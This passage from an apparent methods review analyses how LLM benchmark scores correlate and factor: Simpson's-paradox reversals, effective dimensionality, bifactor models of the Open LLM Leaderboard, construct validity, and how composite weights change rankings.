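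Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to model size and call it a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Size is a natural suspect, because larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, so a pool with a wide range of sizes has a large G. But their own figures suggest that size plays only a small part:

| | 188 selected models | Full leaderboard |
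|---|---|---|
| Correlation between MATH and MuSR | −0.64 | about +0.5 |
| After adjusting for number of parameters | −0.63 | +0.32 |

Adjusting for size closes only about a sixth of the gap between the two columns, so size does not explain most of the reversal. The adjusted figure for the full leaderboard covers the 3,502 models whose size could be determined. The correlation was positive in all seven subgroups of the full leaderboard that were checked, some of them defined by size. But among the 188 models it was negative even within size groups, at −0.68 for models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 for larger ones.

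So the 188 models must differ from the rest in some other way. Sha and Zhao suggest selection or differences in training. The other correlations among the 188 seem to show a contrast between MATH and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, on one side and GPQA and MuSR on the other. GPQA and MuSR correlate at +0.69, while MATH and IFEval each correlate negatively with both.

Federiakin found traces of the same contrast in a much larger pool. In the uncorrected scores, after the general factor was removed, IFEval still correlated at −0.21 with GPQA, −0.16 with MuSR and +0.12 with MATH. Only the negative correlation with MuSR remained after the correction for guessing, so the evidence is weak. Still, the contrast could exist throughout the leaderboard and usually be hidden by large differences in general strength. One plausible cause is that developers often train models specifically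 on mathematics and following instructions after the initial training. Comparing models before and after that stage would test this.

The reversal matters to anyone who uses a published correlation to choose a model. Among five models of similar strength, those better at mathematics may be worse at writing stories, even though the full leaderboard doesn't show this trade-off. A correlation calculated from models similar to the ones being compared is more useful than the published one.

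### How dimensionality changes with model strength

Sha and Zhao also sorted the 4,576 models by average score and calculated effective dimensionality (ED) for successive groups of 500. With six benchmarks, ED can range from 1 to 6. It was 2.65 for the weakest models, fell to 1.40 for those in the upper middle of the ranking and rose to 2.52 for the strongest. The fall became clearer when they gave every benchmark the same variance within each group, so it isn't caused by scores bunching at the top of a benchmark's scale.

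They think ED rises among the strongest models because those models were trained differently, for example with a focus on reasoning or on following instructions. This is plausible, but the rest of the curve may have simpler causes. Weak models score close to chance on several of these benchmarks, and noise raises ED. In the upper-middle range, many models may be fine-tunes of a few base models. If most of a group of 500 came from two base models, the difference between those two could account for most of the variation, and ED would be close to 1. Repeating the calculation with one model per base family would help separate these explanations.

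On SWE-bench Verified, ED fell by 28% as the average agent improved from solving 25% of the tasks to solving 66%. The trend vanished when Sha and Zhao looked only at the 70 tasks whose variance had hardly changed. Much of the fall therefore came from tasks that no longer separate the agents because nearly every new agent solves them. The fall does not by itself show that newer agents have become more alike.

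Differences in the agents' age can also create a dimension. The second component of SWE-bench Verified explains 7% of the variance and separates agents from before 2025 from later ones. If one agent is picked at random from each period, their scores on this component place them in the correct periods 97% of the time. Sha and Zhao interpret the component as a change in how agents navigate a code repository. It would probably shrink or disappear in a pool limited to recent agents.

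Because ED also rises with the number of models, a larger pool can seem more varied than it is. MMLU-Pro's ED was 6.8 with 47 models and 20.8 with a different set of 118, but it rose only from 15% to 18% of the baseline for unrelated items.

### Checks to run

#### Drop a family of benchmarks

The most common check is to leave out one benchmark at a time, but it is often too easy to pass. In the invented example with ten safety benchmarks, removing one lowers the safety eigenvalue only from 8.2 to 7.4. Maimon and colleagues found that leaving out any one of their 44 tasks rotated the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. They did not leave out a whole family of tasks, such as all those that involve reading and summarising documents.

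Removing one benchmark at a time is more informative when the set is small and varied. Among the six leaderboard benchmarks, removing IFEval changed ED by 0.30, while removing MMLU-Pro changed it by less than 0.02 because MMLU-Pro and BBH rank models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96).

An analyst should define the benchmark families by both topic and scoring method before looking at the factors. Removing every benchmark that uses a particular judge can reveal that a "safety" factor depends on that judge. Removing every safety benchmark can show whether the other dimensions keep their meaning, but it will remove the safety factor whether or not that factor was real. A better way to test the safety factor itself is to replace the safety benchmarks with different ones intended to measure the same thing.

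#### Give families equal weight

If one family has ten benchmarks and another has six, the analyst can give the two families equal influence by standardising every column and then dividing it by the square root of its family's size. In the invented example, this changes the leading eigenvalues from 8.2 and 4.5 to 0.82 and 0.75, so the two dimensions become almost equal in size. The analyst has to use covariances, because correlations would undo the weighting.

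Weighting families equally works poorly when a family has only one benchmark. A lone safety benchmark would have an eigenvalue of 1.0, compared with 0.75 for reasoning, and would form the largest dimension even if its scores were pure noise. It is safer to repeatedly draw the same number of benchmarks from each family, leaving out families that are too small, and record how often each dimension appears.

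Weights also affect rankings. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six leaderboard benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When they kept the weights closer to equal, the top model changed in 12% of the draws.

#### Split the models by size, age and developer

Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of their models, five times, and the factors changed little each time. Random removal, like a random split into halves, leaves models of every type in the pool, so splitting the models by size, by age, or into open and closed is a harder test. Each group then has fewer models, which makes the results noisier, so the analyst should compare the differences between these groups with those between random groups of the same sizes.

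Some relationships between benchmarks hold across different groups of models. The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao examined, which included the Qwen and Llama families and models with at least 30 billion parameters. The ED of the six benchmarks varied more, from 1.49 to 2.20.

The mix of developers matters most on safety benchmarks, because each developer has its own policy on what models should refuse. Of the 192 models in the eight-benchmark study, 36 came from Alibaba, 19 from Mistral and 17 from OpenAI. An analyst could repeat the factor analysis leaving out one developer at a time, or after subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores. If the link between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones disappeared after the subtraction, it would reflect differences between developers' policies.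 If the link remained, it would also exist among models from the same developer.

#### Compare the loadings

Two analyses may both find three factors without finding the same three. Maimon and colleagues compared solutions using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which for two lists of loadings a and b is

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ, is 1 if two sets of loadings are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. Because signs and rotations are arbitrary, the analyst has to align the two solutions before computing it. Fairly high values can be misleading when all the loadings are positive. For three benchmarks with loadings of (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) in one pool and (0.3, 0.9, 0.9) in another, φ is 0.79, even though the first benchmark is strongly related to the factor in the first pool and only weakly related to it in the second.

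## When a dimension may be called a capability

The statistics alone do not support the conclusion that every model has some amount of reasoning ability and that this amount determines how many questions it passes. Readers tend to assume this when an analyst names a dimension "general reasoning". The conclusion depends on four claims, and evidence for one is not enough to establish the next.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
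|---|---|
| Models that pass some of the items tend to pass the others | Positive correlations in a pool without near-copies |
| One dimension accounts for these correlations | Tests against random data, and no better prediction of hidden answers with more dimensions |
| The dimension deserves its name | High loadings for items that need the named ability, and low loadings for items that share only their format or difficulty |
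| Each model has something that fits the name and causes its answers | Experiments that change this thing in a model and find that its answers change |

The methods so far mostly concern the first two claims. For the third, analysts usually read the highest-loading items and choose a name that fits them. This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but not a test of it. The fourth claim is about causes, which correlations between models cannot establish.

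### Existence and cause

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) use the fourth claim as their definition of validity. They argue that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A test can therefore predict an attribute well without measuring it. The date, for example, predicts the temperature in Oslo fairly well but doesn't measure it, because the temperature doesn't affect the date.

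Stewart and colleagues applied this definition in their HarmBench audit. They separate the data (which requests a model refused), the claim (that a higher-scoring model refuses harmful requests more consistently) and the warrant that connects them (that a single disposition drives the answers). They consider refusal of harmful requests a good candidate for a real attribute because developers produce it through an identifiable training process. If the warrant holds, one dimension should be enough to explain the results, and equally able models from different developers should pass the same items. HarmBench failed the first test and had mixed results on the second. Passing both would not have proved the warrant, because a different single disposition, such as general caution, could produce the same pattern.

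The fourth claim is also difficult to establish because it is about what happens inside each model, while a response matrix describes differences between models. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), by the same three psychologists, explains this gap with an imaginary test-taker called John. Suppose 70% of people at John's level of intelligence answer a certain question correctly. Each of them might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of them might always get it right and the others never. Both versions give the same data, but 70% is John's own chance of answering correctly only in the first.

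Nobody can check which version is true of people, but language models can answer the same question afresh many times. If a model has a predicted chance of 0.7 on several questions, and passes some every time and fails others every time, the dimension may still be a good summary of how models differ. But the predicted chance would not describe how the model behaves on any one question. Even if every model did pass each of these questions 70% of the time, two models could do so in different ways, for example one by working the answer out and the other by half-remembering it.

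### What else could produce a general factor

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes a psychometric general factor, the first component of a set of test scores, from a psychological one, a single capacity that causes the scores. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that the first can exist without the second. Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated skills and each of ten benchmarks draws equally on a random 500 of them. Any two benchmarks share about 250 skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, and the first component explains 55% of the variance even though none of the skills is general.

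#### Model size

Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so the first component may mainly reflect size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, examined this in 4,395 models and 19 BBH tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by parameter count. In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the tasks, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

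The evidence does not fully support Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. More than half of the variation on the factor is unrelated to size, and tasks still correlate at 0.48 without it. The thesis also reports that the dominant factor disappears in a model that includes size, but transforming the scores seems to have split up the factor. The three largest factors have 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance in that model, and 41%, 37% and 14% in a model that uses the same transformed scores and leaves size out, so including size made almost no difference.

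It is also unclear that size and ability are rival explanations of the factor. Adding parameters may give a model more general ability, which then raises its scores. If so, we would expect the factor to correlate with size whether it measures ability or is only a proxy for size.

#### Release date

Newer models are better at almost everything, so any pool of models that covers several years will have positive correlations between benchmarks. Krakauer measured this effect in the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks studied. The first component explained 90% of the variance. Subtracting a straight-line time trend from each benchmark reduced this to 77% and lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Release date therefore accounts for part of the general factor but not most of it, at least in this small sample.

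Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to show this, because with so few, the first component of four unrelated benchmarks would explain about 60% of the variance by chance.

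Once the first component is removed, the benchmarks correlate at −0.24 on average. Arithmetic makes this figure almost inevitable, although Krakauer interprets it as specialisation beneath the general factor. If a component weights five benchmarks about equally, removing it makes each model's five remainders add up to about zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark has to go with low ones elsewhere. If the remainders also have similar variances, their average correlation is about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, whatever the models are like. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA still correlate at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval (a coding test) at +0.53, although correlations from only 19 models can vary a lot by chance.

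#### Training data

Krakauer suggests that scores on different benchmarks could correlate without any shared mechanism because most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. This explanation requires developers to differ in how much text they use or how well they select it, so that some models have seen more material relevant to every benchmark. Data that all models have in common cannot explain why some score higher than others. Leaked test questions could have the same effect if developers who let one benchmark's questions into their training data tend to let in questions from others.

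### General capability and "Claudiness"

A developer's priorities can also shape the dimensions, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) shows. Epoch AI, a research group, combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To see what this score misses, the group ran a principal component analysis on the underlying data, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

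The first component captured about half the variance. The benchmarks with the most influence on it all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. In a parallel analysis, this component was far above the random level, the second was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise.

The second component gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office work and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The author first guessed that it meant "good at agentic tasks" but bad at vision and maybe at mathematics. A colleague said that it was just Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest scores on the component are all Claude models.

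The five models with the lowest scores are all from OpenAI, so "Anthropic versus OpenAI" would fit the same component. We can't tell from the scores whether the component reflects the type of task, one developer or a contrast between two developers. Repeating the analysis without Anthropic's models would help by showing whether the component still appears. Epoch also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made models from the same family look more alike than they are.

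#### The deep and contingent readings

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

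The deep and contingent worlds can produce identical scores, and therefore the same correlations between benchmarks. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a part common to all the benchmarks and a part specific to that one. In the deep world, the common part is the general ability. In the contingent world, it could come from the developer's budget, because a rich developer can afford to work on every ability separately.

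The best evidence for a shared underlying capability is historical. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks that nobody had trained them for individually. This is hard to explain if models have to acquire each ability separately.

The contingent reading also has a historical example, AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. A more relevant argument is that developers now spend heavily on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if improvement in one area spread to all the others. The Claude component also supports this reading. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics at the time. Epoch AI calls this only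 weak evidence and acknowledges that specialised training might also generalise well.

Training on one kind of task probably helps with some others, by varying amounts. Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that could not have leaked, to see whether results still follow the general dimension. But outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for it.

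In later correlations published by Epoch AI, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (One passage on Epoch's page reverses the two figures, but the rest of the text supports this order.) So models' rankings in mathematics predict their rankings in coding almost as well as their rankings on other mathematics tests. The deep reading predicts this, but so does the contingent one if most developers invest in every category. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and with so few, the correlation between unrelated benchmarks would vary by about ±0.5 by chance. Epoch also warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases will correlate highly for that reason alone.

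A single dimension describes scores less well when the data include people as well as models. Average people find the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. In August 2026 other researchers therefore extended Epoch's index to four axes, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Four axes predicted scores left out of the fit much better than one did.

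The evidence for the number of axes is stronger than the evidence for their names. Only 6% of the score table was filled in, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. The "legacy" axis consists mainly of old benchmarks that nobody has run on recent models, so it may reflect when the tests took place more than any particular skill.

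### The Open LLM Leaderboard under six structures

Hardy and colleagues published the largest study of these questions at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They specified six possible structures in advance, rather than looking for dimensions, and compared them on the answers of about 4,200 models to six benchmarks: IFEval, BBH, MATH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. There were too many items to fit at once, so they drew a small random sample from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to the sampled items, and repeated this 400 times.

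#### The bifactor model

They chose the bifactor model for the rest of their analysis. In this model, every item draws on a general factor g and on one factor s that is specific to its benchmark:

P(pass) = σ(a_g g + a_s s − d)

Here a_g and a_s are the item's loadings on the two factors, and d is its overall demand. The factor model assumes that all the factors are uncorrelated, so s for MATH is how much better or worse a model does at MATH than its general level would predict, not its ability at MATH. A model with a much lower s can therefore be more likely to pass a MATH item. Suppose the item has a_g = 1.5, a_s = 1 and d = 0. A model with g = 2 and s = −1 passes with probability σ(3 − 1) = 0.88, while a model with g = 0 and s = 1 passes with probability σ(0 + 1) = 0.73.

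The table compares how well the six structures predict held-out answers (AUC) and reproduce the correlations between items (CFI). Both measures are best at 1. The last column gives the CFI after the researchers randomly reassigned items to benchmarks, keeping each group the same size.

| Structure | Assumption | AUC | CFI | CFI, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
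| General factor | One ability for everything | 0.90 | 0.76 | (no groups) |
| Hierarchical | A general ability acts through six benchmark abilities | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Correlated factors | Six abilities that may correlate | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Bifactor | A general factor and six unrelated specific ones | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the specific factors may correlate | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

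The bifactor model and the independent-factors model predict held-out answers about equally well, at 0.954 and 0.953, with a standard error of about 0.01 each. They are close even though the benchmarks are related, because a language model's answers to other MATH items are enough to predict its answer to a new one, and the other five benchmarks add little. The independent-factors model still fits poorly, with a CFI of 0.34, because it cannot explain why language models that do well on one benchmark do well on the others.

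The low AUC of the two correlated structures is suspicious. Six correlated factors have only 15 more parameters than six independent ones. With thousands of models, that difference should not cause enough overfitting to lower the AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. A problem in the fitting or scoring seems more likely, so these figures are poor evidence against correlated abilities.

The hierarchical model is close to the bifactor model but describes different causes. General ability affects an answer only through the ability for that benchmark in the hierarchical model, but acts on every item directly in the bifactor model. Likelihood-ratio comparisons favoured the bifactor model in every sample. But bifactor models are more flexible, and Hardy and colleagues note that these models tend to exaggerate the general factor with human data. Hardy and colleagues also state that choosing a structure for its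 fit does not show that its factors exist.

#### What random groups reveal

Moving from one general factor to the bifactor model raises the CFI from 0.76 to 0.84 with the real benchmark groups and to 0.80 with random ones, so almost half of the improvement comes from the model's flexibility. The real groups make a clearer difference to RMSEA, where lower is better. It falls from 0.059 to 0.049 with the real groups but only to 0.058 with random ones. Benchmark labels therefore carry some information, but a good fit alone is weak evidence that "MATH" or "BBH" is a distinct ability.

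None of the six structures fully captured how strongly items from different benchmarks are related. Hardy and colleagues point out that a tendency shared by some models, such as favoring certain answer options, could produce these relationships.

#### Size and tuning

Next, they estimated how each factor varies with model size and training. A tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a rise of 1.05 in g, and this estimate was very stable across samples of items (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect stability). Among the specific factors, only MMLU-Pro's rises much with size (0.52), perhaps because larger models can store more facts. The estimates for the other five lie between −0.08 and 0.13.

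Larger models have a higher general level, g, which raises their chance of passing GPQA and BBH items. The near-zero estimates mean only that larger models do not improve on these benchmarks by more than g predicts. The paper's suggestion that size brings diminishing returns for the complex reasoning in these benchmarks therefore doesn't follow from the estimates.

Tuning has opposite relationships with the factors specific to IFEval and MuSR. Models with a chat template, the fixed format that instruction-tuned models use for conversations, are 1.82 higher on the IFEval factor and 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor. Models with only the initial pretraining are 0.86 lower on the IFEval factor and 0.70 higher on the MuSR factor. The two figures have opposite signs for all seven types of model in the analysis, although both are close to zero for one type. This agrees with the contrast that Sha and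 Zhao and Federiakin found between the two benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may weaken looser kinds of reasoning. But they warn against causal interpretations, since developers chose how to train each model and uploaders supplied the labels. The MuSR estimate was also much less stable than the IFEval estimate. Wrapping a multiple-choice question in a chat template changes the prompt, which might lower the score even if the model reasons just as well. Running the same models on MuSR with and without the template would separate the two explanations.

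The contributor, a category based on the uploading account and whether the model is still available, explains about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture and 2% for the type of tuning. Much of the contributor's share probably comes from unrecorded choices about data and training, so developer priorities affect these scores too.

#### How the ranking changes

Finally, they ranked the models by g and compared the result with the leaderboard. The two rankings are similar overall, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the top tenth stay in the top tenth. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% is still in the top 1% when ranked by g, while 64% of the lowest 1% stay in the lowest 1%.

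Hardy and colleagues conclude that noise strongly affects the top positions. Another cause may be that the leaderboard average counts strengths that g excludes by design. A developer who tunes a model to do well on IFEval raises its average without necessarily raising g, and that gain is not noise to someone who needs a model that follows instructions.

### Evidence from outside the response matrix

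#### Predicting new tasks

If a dimension is mathematical ability, a model's position on it should predict the model's results on new mathematics tests better than its results on other tests, such as reading tests. Predicting test results in general is not enough, because a general factor or a proxy for model size would also do that to some extent.

Kearns left out each of the 19 BBH tasks in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of models to predict the scores of the strongest 20% on the omitted task. Predictions from model size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Principal components reduced it to 1.47, and factors that allow for size and measurement error reduced it to 1.16. Scores on other tasks therefore predict performance on a new task much better than size does. The advantage of factors over components is not statistically significant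 (p = 0.64), and 70% of it comes from a single task about sequences of events.

#### Changing the model

Training experiments come closest to what Borsboom and his colleagues require. A researcher could train some copies of a model on agentic coding and others on unrelated text, then give them all the same benchmarks. If the dimension is a real general ability that the training improves, scores should rise on every benchmark in proportion to that benchmark's loading. If only coding scores rise, that supports the contingent reading. To test a refusal dimension in the same way, the researcher could train copies to decline one type of harmful request and check whether they also decline other types. The researcher would still have to rule out simpler effects, such as the model learning the format of the answers.

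Looking inside models can add to this evidence. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) reports a test of 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Each version was given the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one psychological questionnaire and asked to predict the same students' answers to six others. The larger versions reproduced the correlations between human traits but exaggerated them. The researchers also looked for directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to the traits. In larger instruction-tuned versions, these directions were related to each other much as the traits are in people, and versions with a stronger internal pattern exaggerated the trait correlations more (a correlation of 0.68).

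These results suggest that some models represent human traits internally, but they don't show that the models have those traits. The correlation of 0.68 also comes from comparing 14 related models, so it has the same weakness as the correlations between benchmarks. Researchers could test for causation by altering one of these directions inside a single model and checking whether the predicted answers change.

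#### Rating what each item demands

Another approach is to define the abilities before looking at any results. *ADeLe* (2026) defines 18, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. Several experts developed written criteria for rating how much of each ability an item demands. A model's ability profile then comes from how its pass rate falls as each demand rises. Because the ratings depend on the content of the items, they stay the same when the model pool changes, unlike factor loadings.

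The method predicts individual answers well. For 15 models, AUC was between 0.78 and 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and between 0.73 and 0.85 on entirely new tasks. The team also compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what their items demand. For each benchmark, it appears to have listed every ability that was either claimed or measured and calculated the share that was both. SciBench, a set of science problems, had the highest share, at 40%. Nine benchmarks, including a set of SAT questions, had 0%.

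The component analyses count only the dimensions large enough to distinguish from noise in a particular pool, so a model can have many smaller strengths and weaknesses besides. The ADeLe Team considers it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying abilities while also calling their performance uneven. This criticism partly misunderstands the count, but it applies to anyone who treats the count as a complete list of abilities.

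Good prediction doesn't show that the 18 names are the right ones either. A single rating of difficulty would also predict many passes and fails. The team says that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as someone tests how well they predict, which implies that quite different lists could work. A stronger check would combine ratings with factor analysis. If raters who have not seen the results pick out the items that need spatial reasoning, and a factor analysis puts the same items on one dimension, the name has support from two separate sources.

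#### Names borrowed from human tests

Many names for dimensions, such as working memory or extraversion, come from research on people, and they may not fit language models even when the models take the same tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews attempts to give models a standard personality questionnaire. In one, by Dorner and colleagues, models tended to agree both with statements describing a trait and with statements describing its opposite. The five factors found in people did not appear, although the usual check of internal consistency sometimes gave good results. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 56 models with questionnaires and behavioural tasks, and concluded that the profiles mostly reflect the instruments.

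The evidence on cognitive tests is less clear. *CogBattery* (2026) gave such tests to 54 models from 23 families. The first component explained 39% of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Tests of working memory, which correlate at 0.32 in people, correlated at only 0.08 in the models, and the scores were reliable enough to rule out noise as the reason. Tests meant to measure the same ability grouped less closely in models than in people, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.10 to 0.37, so it is unclear whether the human grouping applies to models.

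## What to report when a benchmark mixes capabilities

Evaluators usually have to publish results before anyone has settled how many dimensions a benchmark has or what to call them. The chapter on score reports in *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for test developers, starts from the idea that a test serves a specific purpose for specific users, who act on the scores. So what to report depends on those users' decisions as well as on the benchmark's dimensions.

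### Four options

| Finding | What to report |
|---|---|
| One ability predicts hidden answers about as well as several do | One score |
| Groups of questions separate in more than one pool of models, and each group has enough questions | Separate scores |
| The groups share a strong general ability, but models' remaining strengths and weaknesses are still measurable | A general score plus specific scores |
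| Users need a distinction that the questions cannot make | Results from a rebuilt test |

Reporting a single score can be appropriate even when a test's designers had several skills in mind. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) describes iSkills, a test of computer and information literacy. Experts identified seven areas of performance, but a factor analysis found only one factor, so the test has only an overall score.

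HarmBench is a good candidate for separate scores, and Stewart and colleagues conclude that separating its behaviours is the safest way to use the benchmark. The case is strongest for the copyright requests, because a model that reproduces protected text can expose its developer to harm.

Reporting a general score with specific scores suits a benchmark whose parts correlate strongly but not perfectly. The specific scores show where a model does better or worse than its general level predicts. They need a lot of questions because they are essentially differences. If two parts of a test have the same spread, each have a reliability of 0.8, and correlate at 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of only (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The general score also needs a clear label, since ranking by the general factor can produce a very different top 1% from ranking by the average.

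Rebuilding the benchmark is the only real solution when each question mixes two abilities, because sorting the questions can't separate them. For BBQ, designers could pair each question with one that needs the same reasoning but involves no stereotype. A model that fails both probably has trouble with the reasoning, while one that fails only the original may be stereotyping. Rebuilding also makes sense when nearly every model passes, or when a group of questions is too small to give a reliable score.

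### When one number is still right

A composite score is reasonable if it serves a stated purpose and the evaluator can defend the weights. Take models A (83% on arithmetic, 25% on medicine) and B (50% and 75%) from the invented benchmark. For a company whose work is 80% arithmetic and 20% medicine, the weighted scores are 72 for A and 55 for B. For a clinic whose work is 10% arithmetic and 90% medicine, they are 31 for A and 73 for B. Both composites mix two abilities, but in proportions that match the user's work.

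According to the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003), test developers who weight items differently should document their reasons and process. If they derive the weights from data, the sample should be large and representative of the people who will take the test. Few leaderboards could provide a representative sample, since they include whatever models developers happened to submit.

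Equal weights also need to be justified, and they may not give each benchmark equal influence. Suppose a leaderboard averages two uncorrelated benchmarks, and models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on one and 5 on the other. The average correlates at 0.97 with the first and 0.24 with the second, so the second hardly affects the ranking. Standardising the scores first, so that both benchmarks have the same spread, would fix this.

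### A ceiling on composites

Even with ideal weights, a composite can't closely follow two benchmarks that rank models differently. Let s₁ and s₂ be two benchmark scores with correlation ρ, both standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let c be any third score, standardised in the same way. The sum of its correlations with s₁ and s₂ equals its covariance with s₁ + s₂. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which are 1 for c and √(2 + 2ρ) for s₁ + s₂. So

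corr(c, s₁) + corr(c, s₂) ≤ √(2 + 2ρ)

The smaller of the two correlations is at most half of this:

√(2 + 2ρ) / 2 = √((1 + ρ)/2)

An equal weighting of s₁ and s₂ reaches this ceiling, because it is proportional to s₁ + s₂ and correlates equally with both. Sha and Zhao prove the result for positive weightings of two benchmarks. The argument here covers any score c, so adding more benchmarks to the composite does not raise the ceiling.

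| Pair | Models | ρ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH and MMLU-Pro | 4,576 on the Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| MATH and MuSR | The same 4,576 | about 0.5 | 0.87 |
| MATH and MuSR | 188 selected models | −0.64 | 0.42 |
| OR-Bench-Hard and either HarmBench or SORRY-Bench | 134 chat models | −0.67 to −0.77 | 0.34–0.41 |

(The leaderboard figures are rank correlations, so the ceiling is exact for a composite of ranks and approximate for a composite of scores.)

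An average of BBH and MMLU-Pro scores loses almost no information about either one. An average of MATH and MuSR scores predicts the individual scores poorly among the 188 selected models, but much better across the full leaderboard.

A composite with a low ceiling may still measure something useful. The average of HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard is a poor guide to how often a model refuses harmful requests, but it shows roughly how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the average is noisier than either score because when two benchmarks correlate negatively, most of the real variation cancels out and the random errors do not. If each benchmark has reliability r and their correlation is ρ, the average of the standardised scores has reliability 1 − (1 − r)/(1 + ρ), which is 0.83 when r = 0.95 and ρ = −0.7.

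### How fragile a leaderboard's ranking can be

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models by the average of six benchmarks. Sha and Zhao calculated an effective dimensionality of 1.7 for the six scores, out of a possible 6. BBH and MMLU-Pro rank models almost identically, so a third of the total weight goes to nearly the same signal. That weighting might be defensible if the designers wanted general reasoning to count for a third, but they should choose it deliberately.

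Removing MMLU-Pro reduces that share to a fifth. The leader drops to fourth place, and 1,477 of the 4,576 models move by more than 100 places. But the broad ranking is fairly robust, since nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten and about 97% of all pairs of models keep their order (a Kendall correlation of 0.946).

Changing the weights has a similar effect. The random weightings mentioned earlier, which changed the leader 38% of the time, made every possible mix equally likely. In about 19% of such mixes, a single benchmark has more than half the weight. The table shows what happened when the weights varied less or more:

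| Typical weight of each benchmark | Weightings in which the leader changed |
|---|---|
| 12–21% | 12% |
| 10–23% | 19% |
| Any mix equally likely | 38% |
| Most of the weight on one or two benchmarks | 63% |

Which model ranks first on the leaderboard depends partly on the weights, and even a modest difference in them can change the leader. The current leader ranks 441st on MATH. That is still in the top tenth, but someone choosing a model for mathematics could find 440 with better scores.

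The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. Keeping only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which overlap relatively little, leaves five of the original top ten models in the top ten. Sha and Zhao also searched for the four benchmarks that best reproduce the full ranking and found IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro. This set includes both near-duplicates, BBH and MMLU-Pro, because the full ranking counts their shared signal twice and a subset has to do the same to match it. Reproducing an existing ranking is therefore a poor goal for anyone who wants to remove the redundancy.

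Sha and Zhao suggest flagging pairs of benchmarks that correlate above 0.9, and adding a new benchmark only if its correlations with existing ones are below 0.7. These are useful first checks, but noise lowers correlations, so a redundant benchmark with unreliable scores can still appear to measure something new.

### When a separate score is worth publishing

Splitting a score makes each part noisier, because each part has fewer questions. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed reporting a subscore, the score on one part of a test, only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total score does. A model's true subscore is the average it would get on that part over many equivalent sets of questions. The total score can be the better predictor because it uses more questions, even though the additional questions are less relevant.

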